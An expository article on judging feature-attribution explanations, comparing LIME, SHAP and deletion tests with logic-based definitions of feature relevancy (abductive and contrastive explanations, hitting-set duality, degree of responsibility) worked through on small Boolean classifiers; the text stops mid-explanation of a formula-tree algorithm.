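# Boolean relevancy as a standard for judging feature-attribution explanations

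## Why attribution scores need something to be checked against

Feature attribution is a family of techniques in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. An attribution method gives each feature of a model's input, such as a patient's age or a pixel of an X-ray, a number meant to express how much that feature mattered to a particular output. People use these numbers to catch models that rely on the wrong features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a cancer detector trained partly on scans from a specialist centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. Because that centre's scans show cancer more often, the detector may learn to rely on the stamp. An attribution method should reveal this if its numbers are right, but they are hard to check because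 nobody has the correct numbers to compare them with.

The simplest setting for the problem is a Boolean classifier: a function κ that takes a list of true/false features and returns true or false, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formal literature also requires that κ not be constant. An instance is one particular input together with the classifier's output for it. Real models mostly have richer features than this, but a small Boolean classifier has the advantage that all of its behaviour fits in a table. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use one with three features:

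κ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3)

The first feature works as a switch. When x1 is 1 the output copies x2, and when x1 is 0 it copies x3.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Huang and Marques-Silva work with two instances of it: (1,1,1), with output 1, and (1,0,1), with output 0.

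One can explain such an output by attribution or by selection. Attribution gives every feature a score, which can be negative in some methods but not in others (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*). Selection offers a set of features as the reason for the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats a selection as the answer to a "why" question, meaning that the output stays the same if the selected features keep their values. For (1,0,1), one could select the first two features. The table confirms this selection, since both rows with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 have output 0. Three scores are harder to test because it is not obvious what table would show them to be wrong.

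### Where the scores come from

LIME makes randomly altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) run LIME on images, using 1,500 altered copies and ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps the coefficients small. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly, so they require a model whose output varies smoothly, such as a neural network. SHAP uses a method from game theory that treats the features as players in a team and divides the output among them. Zhou and colleagues point out that each method describes some mathematical property of the model, and that interpreting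 this property as "importance" needs justification.

SHAP scores have an exact definition, separate from the software that estimates them. Write F for the set of all features, m for their number, v for the input in question and S for any set of features. The first ingredient is a function φ that gives each set S a worth. To find φ(S), hold the features in S at their values in v, let the others take every possible combination of values, and average the classifier's outputs:

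φ(S) = (1 / 2^(m − |S|)) × Σ κ(x), summing over all inputs x that agree with v on S

Here |S| is the number of features in S, so 2^(m − |S|) is the number of ways to fill in the remaining features. Weighting these equally assumes a uniform distribution over inputs, and another distribution would generally give different averages. For the instance (1,1,1), with no features fixed, four of the eight rows have output 1, so φ of the empty set is 1/2. Fixing x2 at 1 leaves four rows, three of which have output 1, so φ({2}) is 3/4, an increase of 1/4.

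It would raise the average by a different amount if some other feature were already fixed. With x1 fixed at 1, the average is 1/2 before x2 joins and 1 afterwards. The Shapley value of a feature i averages such changes over all the sets that i could join:

Sv(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) ], summing over all sets S ⊆ F that leave out i

The second bracket is the change in average output when i joins S. The first is the weight of that change, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. The weight is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, those before i are exactly the ones in S. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each set containing one other feature has 1/6, and the set of both others has 1/3. The scores of all the features add up to the classifier's output minus its overall average, so they sum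 to 1/2 at (1,1,1) and −1/2 at (1,0,1).

The number of sets doubles with every added feature, and exact computation is generally intractable for larger classifiers, so the SHAP tool estimates the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, therefore distinguish the tool's output from the exact score, since an error in the output need not be an error in the exact score. They also object to the exact score because its justification rests on general axioms of fair division, and nobody has proved that it captures any particular property of explanations. The Shapley value is unique only once someone has chosen a function φ that assigns a worth to each set. Létoffé and colleagues stress that a different φ gives different scores, and that the theory of fair division does not settle which φ suits a classifier.

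### Substitutes for the true scores

Attribution methods often give conflicting scores for the same output. Deciding which is right requires the true scores, but as Yang and Kim (2019) write in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, "we do not know which input features are in fact important to a model". *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) still calls the true explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" on real-world data, because it depends on what the network learned, possibly a shortcut that no human would think of. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) add that some methods never had a separate definition of what they should find. They observe that LIME's inventors did not define which features it should highlight, so the algorithm serves as its own definition of importance.

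Human judgement is not a reliable check on attribution scores. A radiologist who expects the detector to use the tumour may mark down an attribution that correctly points to the time stamp. Researchers have devised many automatic measures instead. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They found no consensus on when to use which measure, and few of the measures come with a threshold for a good explanation.

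The deletion test is one of the most popular ways to evaluate attribution scores. The tester removes features from the input in order of attribution, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the attribution is good, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the top-ranked features first. The area under each test's output curve summarises the method's performance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these tests are attractive because they need only the model and no human annotation. They remain common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, rates methods by the insertion area minus the deletion area, and it alters the image in two different ways because earlier work had found the results sensitive to such settings.

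Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the tester has to replace it with something, such as a zero, an average value or random noise. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They then proved that the ranking also changes for a linear model. If the replacement is zero, the best methods are Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RISE and Gradient-Input; if the tester adds uniform noise, the best are Saliency and SmoothGrad. This is because setting a feature x with weight w to zero shifts the output by w times x, whereas adding noise shifts it by w times the noise, which does not depend on x. Insertion rankings changed less, but they found that 80% of the insertion score comes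 from images far from anything the network normally sees.

Retraining the model without the deleted features would make the altered inputs more like its training data. But as Yang and Kim note, this tests a different model from the one that needed explaining.

Deletion also fails when features are redundant. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an OR with two active inputs. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so the test counts whichever is removed first as useless. The same thing happens in the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1). Changing only x1 or only x3 to 0 leaves the output at 1, but changing both lowers it to 0.

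Researchers can instead construct the data so that they know in advance which features should matter. Yang and Kim pasted cut-out objects into photographs of scenes, 100,000 images in all, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. An object should then matter more to the first network than to the second. But it is hard to ensure that a network uses what the researcher planted. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier dataset of this kind, in which only the background was supposed to matter, and found that a network could reach high accuracy from the foreground alone. They therefore reassigned the labels at random and then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to the images of one class only. A network with near-perfect accuracy must then be relying on the artefact, and practically all the attribution should fall within the altered region. None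 of the five methods they tried achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets a network's weights by hand, so there is no doubt about what the network has learnt. The benchmark provides true scores for a plain AND and a plain OR, but lists the ground truth as unavailable for Boolean formulas in general, which include the three-feature classifier. So even if we know exactly how a classifier works, we can't determine what the attribution scores should be until we define what a score means.

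In the most recent of these benchmarks, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a component as the change in output when they remove or alter it. They tested nine methods on images, time series and tables of data, and none matched the true importance consistently. On the tables, the plain gradient method reached a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, against 0.56 for LIME and 0.60 for KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP estimators. In that experiment, they altered a feature by lowering it one step on a scale of 100. The resulting change in output is very nearly what a gradient measures, so the high score probably owes more to the definition of true importance than to any general merit of gradients. On black-and-white drawings of birds, where they removed whole body parts, the same method scored 0.38.

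The phrase "ground truth" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the features that are connected with the label in the world or to those that drive the model's output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the second meaning, but Haufe and colleagues argue that most practical uses of explanations also need the first. Suppose a model has to predict Y from two features, where X2 is independent of Y and X1 equals Y minus X2. The best model adds X1 and X2, so it needs X2 even though X2 alone carries no information about Y. An attribution method that gives X2 a high score describes the model correctly but may still mislead a doctor who is looking for causes of a disease.

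### An answer read off the classifier

Logic offers a standard only for the question about the model. It starts from selections of features whose values guarantee the output. A feature is relevant to an instance if it belongs to at least one such selection from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. The test needs no replacement value, because the guarantee has to hold for every value the remaining features could take. It also needs no retraining, planted data or human judge. Two people who apply the definition to the same table must get the same answer.

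Boolean relevancy is still a choice of what importance means, and a critic may prefer another. Its advantage over the benchmark that favoured gradients is that it does not come from an attribution method. It is coarser than a score because it only sorts features into two classes, so it cannot be used to check whether 0.4 should have been 0.3. On the usual reading, which Huang and Marques-Silva adopt, a feature with a score of zero contributes nothing and a feature with any other score contributes something. One would then expect all the irrelevant features, and no others, to score zero, and relevancy can be used to find scores that conflict with this.

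At (1,0,1), x3 seems irrelevant, because when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the output is 0 whether x3 is 0 or 1. But x3 decides the output in all four rows where x1 is 0, so the classifier does use it, and a method that averages over many rows may well give it some credit.

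## What makes a feature relevant to one prediction

To make relevancy exact, take an instance with input v and output c, where c = κ(v), and let F again be the set of all features. A set X of features is a sufficient set if every input that agrees with v on X has the output c:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

The full set F is always sufficient, because the only input that agrees with v on every feature is v itself. But listing all the features is a useless explanation, so a good definition must exclude superfluous features. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset, so removing any feature makes it insufficient. Any sufficient set can be reduced to an AXp by checking its features one at a time and dropping each one whose removal leaves the remaining set sufficient. Every sufficient set therefore contains at least one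 AXp, and most of the arguments below depend on this.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one AXp of the instance, irrelevant if it belongs to none, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Necessary features are also relevant, because every instance has at least one AXp.

Consider the instance (1,1,1) of the three-feature classifier, which has output 1. No single feature is sufficient: (1,0,0) shares the value of x1, (0,1,0) shares that of x2, (1,0,1) shares that of x3, and all three inputs have output 0. The pair {1,3} fails too, again because of (1,0,1). The pairs {1,2} and {2,3} both work, so they are the AXps. Huang and Marques-Silva write each AXp as a rule:

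IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN κ = 1

IF x2 = 1 AND x3 = 1 THEN κ = 1

All three features are relevant, and feature 2 is necessary. The second rule includes x3 even though the classifier copies x2 and ignores x3 when x1 is 1. This is because when x2 and x3 are both 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x1, so someone who knows only x2 and x3 can be sure of the output.

At (1,0,1), x2 and x3 differ, and they do not determine the output without x1. The only AXp is {1,2}, with the rule "IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 0 THEN κ = 0", so features 1 and 2 are necessary and feature 3 is irrelevant.

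### From abduction to classifiers

The terms come from research on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would account for it. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sailor who arrives for the usual Wednesday race and finds nobody there. The sailor knows three rules: a calm Wednesday means no race, a stormy Wednesday means no race, and it rains on Wednesdays. The hypotheses are "Wednesday", "calm", "storm" and "raining". An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the rules and, together with them, implies that there is no race. The minimal explanations are {Wednesday, calm} and {Wednesday, storm}. "Wednesday" is therefore necessary, "calm" and "storm" are relevant but not necessary, and "raining" is irrelevant.

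Schmidt and colleagues use the example to show why the definition of relevance needs minimal explanations. The set {Wednesday, calm, raining} also implies that there is no race, so if it counted as an explanation, rain would be relevant. The effect would be worse for classifiers, because the full feature set F is always sufficient and every feature would therefore be relevant to every prediction.

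In 1995, Eiter and Gottlob analysed how hard it is to decide whether a given hypothesis is relevant or necessary in abduction. Research on classifiers arrived at the same kind of explanation through the theory of Boolean functions. An implicant of a Boolean function is a combination of feature values that guarantees the output 1, and it is prime if no proper part of it does. The three-feature classifier has three prime implicants: x1 = 1 with x2 = 1, x1 = 0 with x3 = 1, and x2 = 1 with x3 = 1.

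Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed to explain a decision by the prime implicants that match the instance, and called these PI-explanations. A Bayesian network classifier computes a probability and answers yes if it reaches a threshold. However it arrives at the probability, it defines a function from features to yes or no, and PI-explanations concern that function. One of their examples decides university admissions from four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and a good grade average. An applicant with all four is admitted, and the decision has three PI-explanations:

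- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

All four features are relevant and none is necessary. The explanations differ in length because minimality only requires that no feature can be dropped from an explanation. If the definition accepted only the shortest explanation, the exam would be irrelevant here.

A second applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. The classifier rejects this applicant, and the only PI-explanation consists of the exam and the grades. Work experience is irrelevant to the rejection even though it raises the probability of admission from 0.16% to 25.5%, because both figures are below the 50% threshold and relevancy concerns only the decision. A score calculated from the probability could reasonably give work experience some credit,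 so a comparison with relevancy has to use scores calculated from the yes/no decision.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that being a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier, whereas an AXp must also fit the instance. In the three-feature classifier, three minimal combinations guarantee the output 0: x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, x1 = 0 with x3 = 0, and x2 = 0 with x3 = 0. Feature 3 has the value 0 in both combinations that include it, so neither applies at (1,0,1), where its value is 1.

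In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) joined the two lines of research. They treat a classifier's prediction as the observation, the instance's feature values as the hypotheses, and a logical description of the classifier as the background knowledge. A set of feature values explains the prediction if, together with the classifier's description, it implies the prediction. The consistency requirement is always met, because the instance makes all the hypotheses true at once. The minimal explanations are the prime implicants, contained in the instance, of the statement "if the classifier is as described, the prediction follows".

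This formulation also covers non-Boolean features. In one example, a classifier takes two integers and returns 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the inputs 3 and 2 the output is 1, and each integer is an AXp by itself. The method needs only a description of the model that an automated reasoning program can handle, and it has been applied to neural networks.

One explanation can give a very partial picture. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican they found 30 PI-explanations, the shortest of which contained nine votes. In general, the number of PI-explanations can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, give this as a reason to ask which features occur in at least one explanation and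 which occur in all of them. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) had earlier taken both questions from logic-based abduction and posed them for several widely used families of classifiers.

AXps are also called "PI-explanations" or "sufficient reasons", but Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) note in *EXPLAINER* that some authors use "sufficient reason" for any sufficient set, minimal or not. Under that broader definition, calling a feature relevant whenever it occurs in a sufficient reason would again make every feature relevant.

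### Changes that flip the output

One can also explain a prediction by what would have changed it. A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if changing features in Y, and no others, can change the output:

there is an input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed. Minimal means that no proper subset is enough. When the features are Boolean, every feature in the set therefore has to change, so each CXp corresponds to exactly one altered input.

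At (1,1,1), changing x2 gives (1,0,1), with output 0, so {2} is a CXp. {1,3} is also a CXp, but a deletion test gives the wrong result for this pair because the output falls to 0 only when both features change. At (1,0,1), changing x1 gives (0,0,1) and changing x2 gives (1,1,1), both with output 1. The CXps at (1,0,1) are {1} and {2}.

| Instance | Output | AXps | CXps | Relevant | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
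| (1,1,1) | 1 | {1,2}, {2,3} | {2}, {1,3} | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | {1,2} | {1}, {2} | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

In both rows, the same features occur in the AXps as in the CXps. This holds for every instance because of minimal hitting set duality. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it does. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) states that the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps and vice versa, and credits this result to work from 2020.

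A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside Y are not a sufficient set. This follows directly from the two definitions.

1. Suppose that X misses some CXp Y, so that all of X lies outside Y. The features outside Y do not guarantee the output, and X, which holds no more than these, does not guarantee it either.
2. Suppose instead that X is not sufficient. Then the features outside X form a weak contrastive explanation. This contains a CXp, and X misses it.

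A set of features is sufficient exactly when it hits every CXp, so the AXps, which are the minimal sufficient sets, are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps. Similarly, a set of features can change the output exactly when it hits every AXp, since any AXp it missed would keep the output unchanged.

A feature therefore belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp, so relevancy is the same under either kind of explanation. If i belongs to an AXp X, then X without i is no longer sufficient, so it misses some CXp Y. But X hits Y, so i is the only element they share, and i belongs to a CXp. Exchanging the roles of AXps and CXps gives the converse. The argument also shows that for every relevant feature, some AXp and some CXp have only that feature in common. For feature 3 at (1,1,1), these are {2,3} and {1,3}.

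Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove a version of the duality in which one can read the sets to hit off a formula. Write the classifier as a list of conditions that must all hold for the output to be 1, each of them an OR of simple requirements. The three-feature classifier becomes

(NOT x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3)

At (1,1,1), x2 alone makes the first condition true, while x1 and x3 each make the second true. This gives the sets {2} and {1,3}, which are the CXps. To guarantee the output, one has to hold at least one feature from each set, and the minimal ways of doing so are {1,2} and {2,3}. For (1,0,1), where the output is 0, one uses the conditions for the output 0 instead:

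(NOT x1 OR NOT x2) AND (x1 OR NOT x3)

Here x2 = 0 makes the first condition true and x1 = 1 makes the second true. Feature 3 could have helped make the second condition true only by being 0.

Necessity has a simpler test than relevancy. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output. If a feature i is missing from some AXp, then the other features are sufficient, and changing i alone cannot change the output. If i is in every AXp, then the other features are not sufficient, so changing i alone can change the output. In terms of contrastive explanations, i is necessary exactly when {i} is a CXp. This test can miss every relevant feature. For the admitted applicant with four good features, changing any single feature leaves the decision at yes, so none is necessary, although all are relevant.

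CXps can replace AXps in the definition of a relevant feature but not in that of a necessary feature, although Huang and Marques-Silva remark in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that they could do so in both. At (1,0,1), features 1 and 2 both occur in the only AXp, but the CXps {1} and {2} have no feature in common, so a feature that belongs to every AXp need not belong to every CXp.

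### The sufficiency function

Relevancy can also be defined without listing any explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva introduce a function σ that indicates which sets of features guarantee the output of a given instance. It has one true/false input sᵢ for each feature, where sᵢ = 1 means feature i stays at its value in the instance and sᵢ = 0 means it is free to vary. If S is the set of features with sᵢ = 1, then σ(s) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 otherwise.

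| Features held | σ for (1,1,1) | σ for (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 |

For (1,1,1), σ is s2 AND (s1 OR s3). For (1,0,1), σ is s1 AND s2, which does not contain s3, so feature 3 is irrelevant. This follows from a theorem that a feature i is irrelevant exactly when switching sᵢ between 0 and 1 leaves σ unchanged for all values of the other inputs.

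Huang and Marques-Silva derive the theorem from known results about prime implicants, but it also has a direct proof. Suppose that i belongs to an AXp X. Then σ is 1 for X and 0 for X without i, so σ depends on sᵢ. For the other direction, suppose that σ depends on sᵢ. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so there is an insufficient set S without i that becomes sufficient when i is added. The larger set contains an AXp, which must include i, because otherwise it would lie inside S and make S sufficient. Therefore i is relevant.

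Under the theorem, irrelevancy is a demanding condition, since feature i is relevant if adding it to even one set of held features makes a difference. At (1,1,1), feature 3 is relevant because {2} is not sufficient but {2,3} is. At (1,0,1), feature 3 is irrelevant because adding it to any of the four possible sets leaves σ unchanged.

Exact SHAP scores are based on a function φ that gives the average output for each of the same sets of held features. For a Boolean classifier, σ is 1 exactly when this average equals the output being explained. But φ can change even when the held features don't guarantee that output. At (1,0,1), holding feature 3 raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, while σ remains 0.

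### What an irrelevant feature cannot do

If feature i is irrelevant, removing it from any sufficient set leaves a set that is still sufficient. This follows from the theorem about σ. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that an explanation should never mention an irrelevant feature, because a smaller set would give the same guarantee. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that explain equally well. The theorem shows only that the feature can be dropped. Their conclusion also requires the premise that an explanation should leave out whatever can be dropped. This premise is modest, because without it the full list of features would count as an explanation.

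An irrelevant feature is also absent from every minimal set of features whose change flips the output, since these sets are the CXps. This connects relevancy with adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from a given input but receive a different output. For Boolean features, Hamming distance can measure this difference by counting the features on which two inputs disagree. The features that change in a closest adversarial example always form a CXp, because if changing only some of them also flipped the output, that would give a closer adversarial example. So no closest adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature.

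A feature can be relevant even if the closest adversarial examples don't change it. The nearest input to (1,1,1) with a different output is (1,0,1), which changes only feature 2. Features 1 and 3 are relevant because they form the CXp {1,3}, and changing both gives an input at distance 2 with a different output. This CXp is minimal, even though another is smaller, because changing either feature alone doesn't change the output.

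A more distant adversarial example can change irrelevant features, but there is always a closer one that does not. This is because the changed features form a weak contrastive explanation, which contains a CXp without the irrelevant feature. Restoring only that feature to its old value may not give the closer example, however. Take the classifier x1 AND (NOT x2 OR x3) at (0,0,0), where the output is 0. The output can become 1 only if x1 changes, and changing x1 alone is enough, so {1} is the only CXp and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. Changing all three features gives (1,1,1), with output 1. Restoring feature 3 gives (1,1,0), with output 0. Restoring feature 2 as well gives (1,0,0), with output 1. An irrelevant feature can thus determine the output once other features have changed, but it never has to change for the output to change.

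### Relevant to a prediction, useful to the classifier

In the three-feature classifier, feature 3 is irrelevant at (1,0,1) but matters to the function as a whole. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the output on at least one input. Feature 3 is useful because (0,0,0) has output 0 and (0,0,1) has output 1. A feature that is not useful can be fixed at any value without changing the classifier, though a formula may still mention it. In one of their examples, x1 appears only in the conditions (x1 OR NOT x2 OR x5) and (NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR x5), which together are equivalent to (NOT x2 OR x5).

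By the test for necessity, a feature is useful exactly when it is necessary to at least one instance. Feature 3 is necessary to the four instances with x1 = 0. Among the four with x1 = 1, it is relevant to (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) and irrelevant to (1,1,0) and (1,0,1).

The position of the switch does not determine whether feature 3 is relevant. The instances (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) have the same output and differ only in x3. At (1,0,0), x2 and x3 are both 0, which guarantees the output 0 whatever the value of x1, so {2,3} is an AXp alongside {1,2}. Changing x3 to 1 leaves the output at 0 but removes {2,3}, the only AXp that contained feature 3, so feature 3 is no longer relevant.

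## Choosing among rival definitions of a relevant feature

Researchers who test attribution methods on Boolean formulas don't all use AXp membership to decide which features should get a nonzero score. In x1 OR x2 with both features at 1, either value guarantees the output 1, so {1} and {2} are both AXps and both features are relevant by that test. But changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so one could also conclude that neither matters. The exact SHAP score of each feature is 1/8, and whether it should be zero depends on the definition.

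The simplest alternative to AXp membership counts a feature as relevant if changing it alone flips the output. This takes one extra run of the classifier per feature and no search. This test picks out exactly the necessary features, by the result of Capdevielle and Cifuentes.

Averaging this test over all inputs gives an older measure, Boolean influence, which is the probability that changing a feature flips the output on a randomly chosen input. *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) credits it to Ben-Or and Linial (1985) and mentions its use in measuring the power of actors in voting schemes. In x1 OR x2, feature 1 can flip the output only when x2 is 0, so its influence is 1/2. In the three-feature classifier, feature 1 can flip the output when x2 and x3 differ, feature 2 when x1 is 1, and feature 3 when x1 is 0, so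 all three have influence 1/2. Influence describes the whole function, so it is the same for every instance and can't show that feature 3 is irrelevant at (1,0,1).

In *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (2020), Tritscher, Ring and colleagues needed a definition of relevance for single inputs. They built datasets from AND, OR and XOR, each with 12 features and all 4,096 combinations of their values. Every row lists its relevant features, according to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*. Their research group's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the definition as an adaptation of Boolean influence that determines when a feature is relevant to an operation's output.

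*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) defines relevance more specifically, counting a feature as relevant if it is decisive for its parent in the formula. The parent is the operation that takes the feature as an operand. In 0 AND 1, the 0 is relevant because changing it changes the result, but the 1 is not.

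When a formula has only one operation, this operand test agrees with the test of changing one feature alone. In longer formulas, if one applies the test as Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe it, the answer can depend on the brackets. Consider x1 AND x2 AND x3 at (0,0,1):

- Written as (x1 AND x2) AND x3, the formula has no relevant feature, since no single change alters the operation that the feature belongs to.
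- Written as x1 AND (x2 AND x3), it has one, because changing x2 turns the inner AND from 0 to 1.

The AXps are {1} and {2} in both cases, because they depend only on the function. An attribution method that works from the classifier's inputs and outputs can't determine which brackets the tester had in mind, so judging it by them would be unfair.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object to the operand test for a different reason. They argue that both values in 1 OR 1 are important to the result, even though neither is decisive. They say the same of 0 OR 0, although the operand test already counts both values in that case, since changing either one flips the result.

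### The degree of responsibility

Their replacement comes from the theory of actual causation, which studies what it takes for one particular event to have caused another. It grades a feature by how many other features have to change before it becomes decisive. A witness for feature i is a set W of other features that meets three conditions:

1. Changing any of the features in W, but not i, leaves the output as it was.
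2. Changing all of W together with i changes the output.
3. No proper subset of W meets the first two conditions.

If the smallest witness for feature i has k features, the degree of responsibility of i is 1/(k + 1). A feature without a witness has responsibility 0. In 1 OR 1, changing x2 alone leaves the output at 1, but changing x1 as well makes it 0. So {2} is the smallest witness for feature 1, whose responsibility is 1/2. In 0 OR 0, changing either feature alone flips the output, so the empty set is a witness for each feature and each has responsibility 1.

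| Case | Output | Features in an AXp | Features that flip the output alone | Operand test | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 AND 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 OR 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | none | none | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 0 OR 0 | 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 XOR 0 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 and 1 |

The definitions disagree only about 1 OR 1, where each feature is enough without the other, and would disagree about 0 AND 0 for the same reason. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) takes another view of such cases: one positive input is enough to explain an OR with output 1, and one negative input is enough for an AND with output 0, whereas an XOR with output 1 needs all its inputs. Each of these selections is an AXp. An explanation is therefore expected to convey one AXp, whereas relevancy collects the features of all of them. An attribution that gives x1 all the credit for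 1 OR 1 would meet the one-AXp standard, but the zero for x2 would be a mistake under relevancy. Asking for one AXp is reasonable if the user wants a single reason, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular feature should have scored zero.

The test of changing one feature alone handles redundancy worse, because it can leave a prediction with no relevant features. This happens for the admitted applicant with four good features, so every non-zero score for this applicant would be an error.

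### Why responsibility agrees with relevancy

For Boolean features, responsibility and AXp membership agree on which features are relevant, because a set W is a witness for feature i exactly when W together with i forms a CXp.

Suppose first that Y is a CXp containing i, and let W be the rest of Y. Changing all of Y can flip the output. Because Y is minimal, changing only features in W can't flip it, and no smaller set could replace W, so W is a witness.

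Now suppose that W is a witness for i. By the second condition, changing W and i together flips the output. No proper subset of these features is enough to flip it. A subset without i fails by the first condition. If a proper subset with i flipped the output, its other features would form a smaller set meeting the first two conditions, which the third condition rules out. So W and i together form a CXp.

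The smallest witness therefore has one feature fewer than the smallest CXp containing i, which gives:

responsibility of i = 1 / (size of the smallest CXp that contains i)

If no CXp contains feature i, its responsibility is 0. Since a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to a CXp, its responsibility is above 0 exactly when it is relevant, and 1 exactly when it is necessary. In the three-feature classifier, the CXps at (1,1,1) are {2} and {1,3}, so features 1, 2 and 3 have responsibilities 1/2, 1 and 1/2. At (1,0,1), their responsibilities are 1, 1 and 0.

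A tester can thus use relevancy to check which scores should be zero and responsibility to check the sizes of the others. But responsibility is a coarse measure, since it depends only on the size of the smallest CXp containing the feature. The admitted applicant has five CXps, all pairs: work experience with each of the other three features, and grades with either the first application or the exam. All four features have responsibility 1/2, even though work experience occurs in three of the pairs and the exam in two.

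The link also depends on the first condition for a witness, which not every definition of responsibility includes in full. Harder and colleagues require only that changing all of W leaves the output as it was, and place no condition on changing part of W. In the earlier example, x1 AND (NOT x2 OR x3) at (0,0,0), x3 decides the output once x1 and x2 have both changed, so their definition gives feature 3 responsibility 1/3 even though it is irrelevant. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' definition gives it 0, because changing x1 alone flips the output.

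Harder and colleagues also study a modified version that drops the condition and requires only that changing some set W of features makes feature i decisive. In x1 OR x2 at (0,1), feature 1 then has responsibility 1/2, since it becomes decisive once x2 is 0. At every instance, this version gives a positive value to each feature that can flip the output on some input. Its average over all inputs has better mathematical properties, but it can't separate relevant features from features that are merely useful to the classifier.

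### Formulas in which each variable occurs once

Finding responsibilities is intractable in general, and for most formulas Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues go through the whole truth table. But they can find all the responsibilities in time proportional to the length of the formula if each variable occurs only once. Their algorithm treats the formula as a tree, with the features at the bottom and the final operation at the top, and goes through it twice.

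The first pass works upwards and finds the cost of each operation, meaning the smallest number of features that must change to change its value. A single feature costs 1, and a NOT costs the same as its operand. For an operation with two operands, there are three possibilities:

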